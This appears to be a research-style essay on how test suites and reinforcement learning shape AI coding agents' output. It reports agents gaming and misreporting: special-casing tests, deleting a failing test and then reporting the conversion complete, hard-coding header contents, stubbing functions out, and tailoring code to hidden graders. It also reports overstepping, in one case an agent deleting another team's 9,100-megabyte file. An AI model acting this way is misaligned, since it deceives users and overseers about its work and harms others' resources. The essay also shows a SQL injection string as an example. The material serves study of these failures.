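The configurations succeeded on 53.5% of small single-step tasks but only 20.6% of tasks with several steps. They had most trouble controlling which parts of a program depend on which others, and dividing responsibilities sensibly between parts. Tests of behaviour check little of either. If the postage function reads the shop's customer database directly to find a parcel's weight, it will still return the right price, and somebody will discover the dependency when the database changes.

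The benchmark's standard for the right structure is a matter of judgment, and some of the choices behind it are debatable. An engineer might reasonably prefer four short copies to one abstract definition. But each task comes with a plausible future change that the shortcut makes harder, which is a fair basis for preferring one design to another.

### Security faults in passing code

Most tests check that a program does what it should with ordinary inputs. Security depends on what the program does with inputs that somebody has chosen in order to make it misbehave. Here are two versions of a function that looks up a customer's orders in the shop's database:

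```python
# Version C: pastes the name into the command
def find_orders(name):
    return db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

# Version D: sends the name separately
def find_orders(name):
    return db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

Both return Ada's orders for "Ada", and nothing for a customer who has never bought anything. But in version C, whatever the visitor types becomes part of the command to the database. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every order, and the function hands over the orders of all the shop's customers. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it is one of the oldest and best-known faults on the web. (A customer named O'Brien would also break version C, so a lucky choice of test name could expose it.)

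For this kind of fault, f is close to 1, because an insecure program passes the ordinary tests about as easily as a secure one. When f = 1, the formula reduces to p. If 60% of the versions an agent writes are secure, then 60% of the versions that pass are secure, so the user learns nothing about security from the tests. The same is true of structure, unless badly structured programs also tend to behave wrongly, as Stroebl and colleagues found for programs with poor style.

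Good test suites include hostile inputs, but they cover only the attacks someone thought to include. A missed vulnerability is also more serious than an ordinary bug. Stroebl and colleagues note that in security-sensitive software, the harm from an incorrect program that passes its tests may be many times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, a passing program would have to be correct more than 95% of the time to be worth using as is.

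### Code written to fit the test

So far the wrong programs have passed by luck. An agent can also make a program pass without solving the problem:

```python
def postage(kg):
    if kg == 2.5:
        return 9
    return 3 + 2 * kg
```

This passes the five whole-kilo tests and the new test for 2.5 kilos, but a customer with 3.5 kilos pays 10 instead of 11. Programmers call it special-casing when code checks for the inputs used in the tests and returns the expected answers. Passing the tests is then not evidence that the code works for other inputs.

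You can't always identify special-casing by its appearance. Version A is also a list of cases, but it was legitimate because it covered every parcel the shop accepted at the time. The line for 2.5 kilos would be legitimate too if the shop had agreed a special price for that weight. To tell the difference, a reader has to know what the function is for.

An agent can special-case a test without intending to deceive. It might add that line because it treats each failing test as a separate local problem, and training that rewards models for passing tests can make such fixes more likely. Whatever the cause, once an agent shapes wrong programs to fit the visible tests, f for those tests approaches 1, and a pass shows little more than that the agent has seen them.

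Special-casing is one form of what researchers call "reward hacking". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Other forms include editing the tests and interfering with the scoring program. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss reward hacking, Efroni plants loopholes in coding tasks, designed so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

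Hidden tests catch wrong programs, and an agent can't special-case an input it has never seen, but these tests are less useful for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put agents in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files, and compared three ways of detecting this: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. One likely reason is that a program can fail a hidden test through an honest mistake, so the failure alone doesn't show that the agent cheated.

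How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched at the start of December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
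| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

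As that example shows, the benchmark covers agents' work in general, so its rates don't estimate how often agents special-case tests. The margins of error are also large. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

A rough calculation shows how much such a difference could affect the reliability of a pass. Suppose the agent with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 cheats in some share of its wrong attempts and always passes the tests when it does. If that share is 0.8%, a passing program is correct 80% of the time, hardly less than without cheating. If it is 62.8%, a passing program is correct 39% of the time. Passes from two equally able agents facing the same tests would then deserve very different levels of trust.

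Whether an agent cheats to pass tests also depends on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated anyway.

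The instructions in Vaid's experiments made passing the tests the explicit standard, which encourages this behaviour. The problem looks milder in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that the conversion was complete. Test results alone would not reveal this, because a deleted test cannot fail. At a rate of 2%, a developer who runs twenty sessions a day would get a seriously misleading report every two or three days on average.

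### When the check is exact

All these problems come from checks that accept some wrong programs. A few kinds of work have checks that accept only correct results. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. In software, one of the clearest cases is matching decompilation, which hobbyists use to recover the source code of old video games.

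Programmers write a game's source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the numerical instructions that the processor runs. Players receive only the machine code. To decompile a game, somebody writes new source code that does the same thing. In matching decompilation, the new source code must also produce the same machine code as the original, byte for byte, with the same compiler and settings.

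A match guarantees identical behavior on the same machine for every possible input, because the machine code is identical. So f = 0, and the formula gives 100% whatever p is. A weak model that finds a match after a thousand attempts produces as good a result as a strong model that finds one on the first try, which makes the task well suited to an agent that works by trial and error.

But the guarantee covers only agreement with the original, so any bug in the original game must also be in the new source. The match no longer guarantees anything if someone compiles the source for a different machine, which is a common reason for decompiling a game.

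A match also leaves open most of what makes code readable. Suppose the shop's postage function were part of a game. Both of these C versions produce the same instructions:

```c
/* The carrier's tariff: a base charge plus a rate per kilo */
#define BASE 3
#define RATE 2
int postage(int kilos) { return BASE + RATE * kilos; }

int func_80012F4(int a0) { return 3 + 2 * a0; }
```

The compiler discards the comment and replaces `BASE` and `RATE` with numbers before it generates any instructions. The function's name may survive in a debugging table, but companies usually remove these tables before they sell a game. Comparing machine code therefore cannot show that the first version is better than the second. It also cannot detect a misleading name, so the function would match just as well if an agent called it `player_health`.

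Some of the source's organisation survives compilation. Machine code usually keeps the division into functions, and small changes to a line of C can change the instructions, so matching the original bytes rules out many alternative structures. But trying to match them can also make the source worse, because decompilers sometimes add a pointless variable or an odd loop just to make the compiler produce the right bytes.

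Human volunteers used to spend so long matching a function that they often worked out what it was for and could name it accordingly. An agent can match a function without working out its purpose, and leave it with a placeholder name like `func_80012F4`.

In October 2026, Luke Street announced that he was closing decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked the progress of decompilation projects. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) attributes the closure to AI having made a very difficult task easy. According to *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* (Adam, 2026), Street's own reasons were a flood of low-effort AI-generated contributions and people who copied existing projects to build on them separately. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) quotes the complaint that AI has "broken the community aspect".

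None of these reports attributes the closure to unreadable code, so it is at most indirect evidence about structure. It is, however, consistent with what one would expect when an exact check becomes easy to pass. A progress tracker can count matched functions automatically, and raising that count used to take months of human study. Once agents can raise it in an afternoon, a higher count no longer indicates that anyone has learned how the game works.

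## Where the structure of generated code comes from

When several programs would pass the same tests, which one the agent writes depends largely on how its model was trained, first on human code and then through practice on programming problems. The rest depends on how much of the codebase the agent has read.

### Designs learned from human code

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes public source code. If most programmers round up with `math.ceil`, the model becomes likely to write `math.ceil` too. The same applies to larger choices, such as how to divide a web shop into files. This helps readers, because anyone who knows the common designs will recognise them in generated code.

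A common design can still be wrong for a particular project. General habits appear in millions of files, while a project's own conventions appear in a few dozen. This may be why some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected ignored those conventions.

A programmer describes a more serious mismatch in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an essay from February 2026. The agents had to write a parser that could tell variables, theorems and definitions apart. They used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and when these weren't enough they added rules of thumb, such as treating any word under three characters as a variable. The agents rarely proposed a better design themselves, but they implemented one efficiently once the programmer outlined it.

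The programmer guesses that models learn "pragmatic patching" from human code, much of which people wrote under deadlines and from unclear specifications. That is plausible, but it's one person's explanation of two weeks with models from 2025, and later training could produce the same habit.

Later training also depends on what the model already tends to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the result of training as a product of how likely a pattern was at the start and how strongly training selects for it. If 19 out of 20 attempts use a familiar design and one uses an unusual design, and both pass equally often, selection gives no reason for the ratio to change. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), a trait could not spread if none of the possible outputs showed it. Similarly, training on tests can't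 reward an unusual design, however good, until the model tries it.

### One round of training on tests

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents the grader is usually a test suite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that the main reward for writing programs, repairing them and resolving issues came from compiling and running the code. Readability is hard to express as a number, while a test clearly passes or fails.

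*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. In each round, the model attempts 64 issues eight times each, producing 512 trajectories. A patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The training program then subtracts from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other seven attempts at the same issue.

Suppose the issue is the shop's rule for part-kilos, and two of the eight patches pass:

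| Patch | Reward | Score after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One line with `math.ceil` and a comment giving the reason | 1 | 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 |
| A chain of fifty special cases | 1 | 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 |
| A well-organised redesign with one small mistake | 0 | 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29 |
| Five other patches that fail | 0 | 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29 each |

Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the two passing attempts, and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the other six. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same score. A misleading name or a needless copy in a passing patch therefore gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug.

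The patch with fifty special cases gets the same score as the one-line patch. The score doesn't depend on names, comments, duplication, dependencies between parts of the program, or whether anyone could explain the result. The redesign might be one character away from being the best of the eight patches, but it gets the same score as nonsense code.

### Partial credit and cautious patches

The all-or-nothing reward also wastes many attempts. If all eight attempts at an issue fail, or all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that issue. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, only 47.9% of issues gave any training signal on average. Rewarding the share of tests passed is an alternative, but it encourages overly cautious patches.

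Suppose the hidden suite has 100 tests. Five check the new behaviour and 95 are regression tests, so an agent that changes nothing scores 0.95. An agent that reorganises the code, passes all five new tests and breaks eight old ones scores 0.92.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect. Among patches that changed any test result, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive scores went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. The benchmark score of a model trained this way soon fell sharply.

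They identify two more problems with counting passed tests. A hundred trivial tests may check one feature while a single hard test checks another, so the count can favour the patch that does less. Most tests also pass on nearly every patch, so a hard test barely affects the total.

Their method, CodeLift, puts tests that fail on the same patches into one group, and puts patches with identical test results into one group as well. A test group's weight is proportional to the share of patch groups that fail it. Suppose four of the five new tests are easy and one is hard, and the patches fall into three groups:

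| Patch group | Share of tests passed | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only the 95 old tests | 0.95 | 0 |
| Also passes the four easy new tests | 0.99 | 1/3 |
| Passes everything | 1.00 | 1 |

The old tests get no weight because every patch passes them. A third of the patch groups fail the easy tests and two thirds fail the hard one, so the easy tests get a weight of 1/3 and the hard one gets 2/3 after the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If a patch breaks an old test that others pass, that test regains weight.

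CodeLift also scores the program at points during the run when the agent tested it, so useful early work can earn credit even if a later edit spoils it. CodeLift raised a small open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 38.3%, compared with 34.6% for the all-or-nothing reward. The penalty for regressions fell to 1.08 times the reward for progress.

This uses the tests better, but it adds no information about structure, so the single line with `math.ceil` still scores no higher than the fifty special cases.

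### Why agents copy code and patch locally

Suppose the shop already has a function called `billable_kilos` in `customs.py`, which rounds a parcel's weight up for customs forms. An agent fixing the postage searches for "postage", opens `shipping.py`, and writes the same rounding code again. Both copies work, but if the shop later decides to ignore the first 50 grams over a whole kilo, somebody has to find and change both.

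An agent can only reuse code it has found, and a function is hard to find if you don't know its name. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, the programmer complains that the agents were reluctant to read or modify large parts of the codebase. The programmer warns that you can easily end up with 2,000 lines of Python before noticing that most of them duplicate existing code. The agents also forgot the written specification partway through, even when they had read it.

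Limited context can't be the whole explanation, though. In Needle in the Repo, the 17 configurations that wrote separate copies of `add` were working on a very small project that already contained the function. In ten of the twelve small repairs that none of the 19 agents completed, the best agent did edit the right file. The programmer also reports that even when an agent had identified the root cause of a bug, it often said that fixing the cause was too much work and patched the place where the error appeared.

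Tests give an agent a reason to copy a shared function instead of changing it. Suppose ten other parts of the program use the function, and changing it has an independent 2% chance of breaking each one. The chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Adding a modified copy breaks none of them. If the reward requires every test to pass, an agent that copies will therefore be rewarded more often, unless the shared function itself needs fixing.

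The practice tasks may strengthen the habit. Xu and colleagues trained their main model on issues that mostly involved a single file, which gave it little practice at changes that span a program. CodeLift still raised the score from the original model's 12.2% to 20.2% on a benchmark with more multi-file changes, so some skill carries over. That benchmark also scores patches with tests.

These cases show that agents copy and patch locally, but they don't show how much of this behavior comes from limited context. To measure that directly, researchers could give the same agent the same task twice, once with the existing function in view and once without, and count the copies each time.

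### Whether clean code helps agents pass tests

Training on tests could still favour clean code, even though no grader assesses how clean it is. Agents have to read the code they edit and are more likely to make mistakes when it is messy, so clean code may pass more often.

The mathematics supports the objection as far as it goes. Soubki and colleagues show that one step of training changes the average level of a trait according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in the output itself, the equation is:

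change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The trait doesn't have to be part of the reward.

Suppose 60% of a model's patches are tidy, and tidy patches pass 50% of the time while untidy ones pass 40% of the time, so 46% pass overall. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a patch's probability in proportion to the pass rate for its kind. After one round, the tidy share rises to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.46, or about 65%. This increase of about 5 percentage points is the covariance between tidiness and relative pass rate (the pass rate for a patch's kind divided by the overall rate). After ten rounds, 93% of the patches are tidy.

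If the pass rates are reversed, because tidying means changing more working code, the tidy share falls to 55% after one round and 14% after ten. If tidy and untidy patches pass equally often, the share stays at 60%. Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, but small differences in pass rates can add up in much the same way.

Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, so that agreeing often coincided with being correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

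The objection depends on whether clean code and passing tests go together during training. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed weak tests but failed stronger ones broke more style rules, which suggests that the two do go together for short problems. But naming and line length are easy to get right. Good structure helps mostly when somebody next changes the code, and a training task that stops after one repaired issue ends before that happens. Longer tasks, in which the agent has to keep building on its own code, should favour good structure more.

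Even then, training would favour code that is clear to the model, which may not be the same as code that is clear to people. A model's written reasoning can similarly drift from ordinary language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on automatically checked answers sets no limit on this drift. Training a model to imitate examples does set a limit. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of reasoning task, where the original model could not already produce the required behaviour.

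Code has less room to drift because a compiler or interpreter has to accept it, but that requirement constrains names, comments and the division into parts much less. A model could learn to work well with a layout that people find baffling, although Koller's results concern reasoning and don't show that this happens with code.

### Rewarding quality directly

The alternative is to include quality in the reward. Masud and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some systems compare the program with a human solution. PPO-Coder, for example, adds a reward for code whose structure and data flow resemble those of the human solution, so a better design could lose points for being different.

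Other systems use a learned judge, a model trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. A judge can assess readability, but using its scores can reward code that fails tests. Suppose the reward is the average of the share of tests passed and a readability score. A tidy patch that passes 95% of the tests and scores 0.9 for readability gets a reward of 0.925, while an ugly patch that passes them all and scores 0.4 gets only 0.70, so the model learns to write tidy code that doesn't work.

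One answer is to apply the readability judge only after the tests pass. Posterior-GRPO, a system that rewards the quality of a model's reasoning, already gives no credit for good reasoning when a program fails its tests. Under the same rule for readability, a tidy patch that failed its tests would get no credit, and the judge would choose only among patches that work. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main signal and preferences for secondary goals. They also warn that a learned judge's scores can shift as models change.

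Posterior-GRPO's judge evaluates reasoning, and EffiReasonTrans's preference term rewards shorter output for efficiency. Neither rewards code for being easy to change. Repairity comes closer because it ranks candidate repairs by a learned preference, but the preferred repair may not be easy to maintain.

A model can also learn to write code that pleases its judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models adapt their code to what they believe a grader rewards. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training, and three style choices with no right answer: building a list in one expression or in a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop.

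They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying, for example, that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy writes more single quotes than the second, that version is following the grader's preference over the users'. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

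The increase was clear on short Python problems and mixed on programming exercises in a realistic agent environment, the closest of these tests to a coding agent's ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues also show a transcript, chosen because it is striking, in which a model added unrelated text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Part of that program's structure came from the grader, and a reader who didn't know about the grading file could not have explained why the code was there.

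The effect varies a lot between models, and training on tests doesn't always produce it. On the choice between list expressions and loops, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 points in another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the main result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect.

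Researchers are still working out when training produces reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes it more likely, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could apply it to duplication or patch size, but it is meant to explain misaligned behaviour and doesn't establish how training affects code structure.

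The three style choices Højmark and colleagues studied don't settle that either, because a model can switch quotation marks easily, while reorganising a program takes work and risks breaking it. Their results do suggest a danger in using a judge to reward quality. A model that tailors its code to the judge might learn which comments and names score well, but leave the dependencies disorganised if the judge rarely notices them.

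If the reward depended on how easy a program is to change later, code that only looks well structured would be less likely to earn it. The grader could give each passing program to a second agent with a follow-up request, and reward the first agent if the second succeeds. The 512 attempts in a training round could then require up to 512 more. The result would also depend on the second agent's ability and on who chose the request, and a program that another model can easily extend might still be hard for a person to understand.

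## A worked case: the C compiler written by sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) described an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Anthropic published the source code and its full history, and several compiler experts then read or tested it. This makes it possible to compare the test results with what readers found in the code.

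The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. In an average session, an agent read about a million tokens, wrote 70,000, and added 50 lines to the final program, at a cost of $10.

The compiler can build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the database SQLite and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

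Carlini told the agents what he wanted, including compatibility with GCC, a long-established free compiler. He specified a few parts of the design but not how to build them. The agents had no internet access.

### How the agents shared the work

Each agent ran in an outer loop. Every session started afresh, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the design and their progress. The loop had no exit, but one agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that shut down every running copy of the program that ran it.

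No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whatever seemed the next most obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to the shared code. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git, the system that stored the code, accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished a task, it merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file.

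Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wanted the tests to be "nearly perfect" because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When he noticed a new kind of mistake, he wrote tests for it. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in a file to avoid filling the model's context.

Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs so that the agent could notice regressions, but the samples differed between agents. If sixteen agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, their samples together cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). With 1% samples, they cover only about 15%.

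Some agents had special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

### Why the Linux kernel stopped all sixteen

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the sixteen agents could each work on a different bug. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

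Carlini solved this by using GCC, which already compiled the kernel correctly, for most of the files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve one of the files that the agents' compiler had translated. Suppose a kernel has eight files, and the agents' compiler gets only file 6 wrong:

| Build | Files compiled by the agents' compiler | Files compiled by GCC | Does the kernel work? |
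|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | None | No |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 1 to 4, 7 and 8 | No |
| 4 | 5 | All the others | Yes |

Build 2 rules out the first four files, build 3 narrows the fault to file 5 or 6, and build 4 rules out file 5. Each build halves the number of files that could be at fault, so finding one faulty file among a thousand takes about ten builds after the first failure.

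A real kernel build can have many faulty files at once, and the random selection let the agents divide them up. If 20 files in 1,000 are faulty, a random set of 50 contains one of them on average. Sixteen agents with different sets will mostly run into different faults.

Halving doesn't work when two files fail only in combination, because a build that separates them succeeds. Carlini also had to use delta debugging to find these pairs.

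The comparison with GCC gave the agents feedback that pointed to a particular file, and this kind of feedback is why repairing a program takes so much less work than starting again. It did not make the agents any better at writing compilers, and it was only possible because somebody had already written a compiler that could build Linux.

### Where progress stopped

Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every proposed change, and stricter rules against changes that broke existing code. Such rules block bad changes without making good ones easier to find. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. It is unclear from his account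 whether the code's structure contributed to this.

The agents' compiler relies on GCC for the code that runs when an x86 computer first starts, while the processor is in an old 16-bit mode. Linux requires this code to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes. The ARM and RISC-V versions don't need GCC for this stage. The agents had also started on an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration.

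The compiler also produces slow programs. Even with all optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini judged the quality of the compiler's own Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

### What compiler experts found in the code

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a set of components that many modern compilers share. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found the design immediately familiar. The first major change to the code had already laid out a classic compiler, in which one part reads the C program, another improves a simplified version of it called the intermediate representation, and a third writes instructions for the processor. Some of the concepts came straight from LLVM, and all the major parts had design documents. Lattner called the result a "competent textbook implementation" and found nothing new in it.

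Because the compiler's design is unoriginal, someone who knows another compiler can work out where things are in its 100,000 lines, even though nobody planned them in detail.

Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers and a book on the C standard, came to a similar view in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*. After a few hours of reading, he thought the code surprisingly well organised. Each of the 32 source directories had its own explanatory document, averaging 560 lines, or about 18,000 lines in total. Jones suspected that the agents had copied parts of existing compilers, but searches for a selection of the comments found no matches.

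He also guessed that people had given the agents a detailed specification of how the parts should fit together. Carlini's account suggests they had not, so most of the organisation probably came from the model's training.

Both readers also found serious faults. Lattner thought that several choices suggested the agents had aimed at passing tests instead of building general solutions. *The Claude C compiler* (2026), a page of excerpts from his post, includes his three examples:

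- The optimiser reads back the assembly text, a written form of the processor's instructions, when it should work on the intermediate representation. The code that generates the instructions is also poorly divided into parts.
- The parser, which reads the C program, appears to recover badly from errors and to get some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler apparently doesn't read system headers, the files that describe what the operating system provides. It has the contents that its tests need written into it.

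Lattner saw the third as the main problem, because it suggests the compiler won't work well beyond its tests. It resembles a postage function with the tested prices written into it.

Jones found that the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. According to one of the explanatory documents, there is no type checking "during parsing", and Jones remarks that "no type checking" would be more accurate. He attributes the problem to the training data, since most published C code is valid. The tests may be an equally important cause, because SQLite and Linux are also valid programs, and a compiler that never rejects anything can still build them.

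His most telling example is an optimisation called common subexpression elimination. Consider this function:

```c
int twice(int a, int b) { return (a * b) + (a * b); }
```

A compiler with this optimisation produces code that multiplies once and uses the result twice. The agents' compiler contains code for the optimisation, but when Jones examined the instructions it produced for a few small programs, he found that the compiler had not applied it. The function returns the same number either way, so a test that checks only that number will pass.

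Jones (2026) points out in *An LLM generated C compiler* that noticing that an optimisation does nothing takes a very different skill from writing it. A careful reader could also miss this fault, because they would find the code for the optimisation and reasonably assume that it worked.

### Testing beyond the agents' tests

John Regehr's research group built Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that write random C programs to test compilers. When tested with them, the agents' compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs without any warning. A mistranslated program runs but can give wrong answers. For example, `-8u` in C means 4,294,967,288 on a typical machine, because the `u` rules out negative numbers, but the compiler could treat it as −8.

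Regehr (2026) used YARPGen to find more failures, cut each one down to a few lines, and asked Codex, running GPT-5.3, to repair the compiler. After eleven repairs, the compiler ran overnight on about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs and mistranslated none of them. No Csmith programs had guided the repairs, so passing these tests is good evidence that Codex fixed general faults instead of special-casing the examples. With no failures in 200,000 programs, the true failure rate for programs of this kind is probably below 0.0015%.

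Regehr notes that a small set of repairs helped, although the compiler could easily have been too specialised for its original tests for that to work. This counts against the harshest reading of Lattner's criticism. But the random programs use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs in how the compiler handles the rest. He also found the eleven bugs elementary, the kind made by a programmer who hasn't read the C standard closely.

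Human compiler writers make mistakes too. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs after three years of using Csmith, a random testing tool (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But in mature compilers, random testing mostly finds bugs in the complicated optimisers, not in basic arithmetic.

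In his post, Regehr asked whether Codex's repairs were good in any sense beyond working. He answered that he didn't know, and wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." The compiler had become much more reliable without anybody learning more about how it works.

### What a compiler has that most projects lack

The C language has a published standard, which settles most questions about what a valid program should do. People have spent decades writing test suites for C compilers. GCC can also supply a correct answer for almost any new program, including those Csmith generates.

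A shop that wants new software usually has no written specification, no test suite, and no existing program to compare the new one with. The owner might be the only person who knows its postage rule. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the rule, the tests will probably contain the same mistake.

Willison calls existing test suites of this kind "the cheat code" for building a web browser with AI. The software company Cursor tried to build one in January 2026, and its agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. Google reports that 93 agents built an operating system from a single prompt and that it could run Doom. That is impressive, but it reveals little about how the code is organised.

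The compiler's success therefore isn't a good guide to long projects in general. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long technical tasks, with attempts averaging 27.2 million tokens. In June 2026, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts agents tried to exploit the environment or the checker. Newer models may well do better.

### A later project: Bun

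Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig language. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 agents worked at once and finished in 11 days for about $165,000. The change added more than a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

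Here, people had already designed the structure. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. One rule in the guide, reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, was to handle events the same way as the Zig code. The agents then translated the 1,448 files, and two other agents reviewed each translation.

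The agents still took shortcuts. When told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

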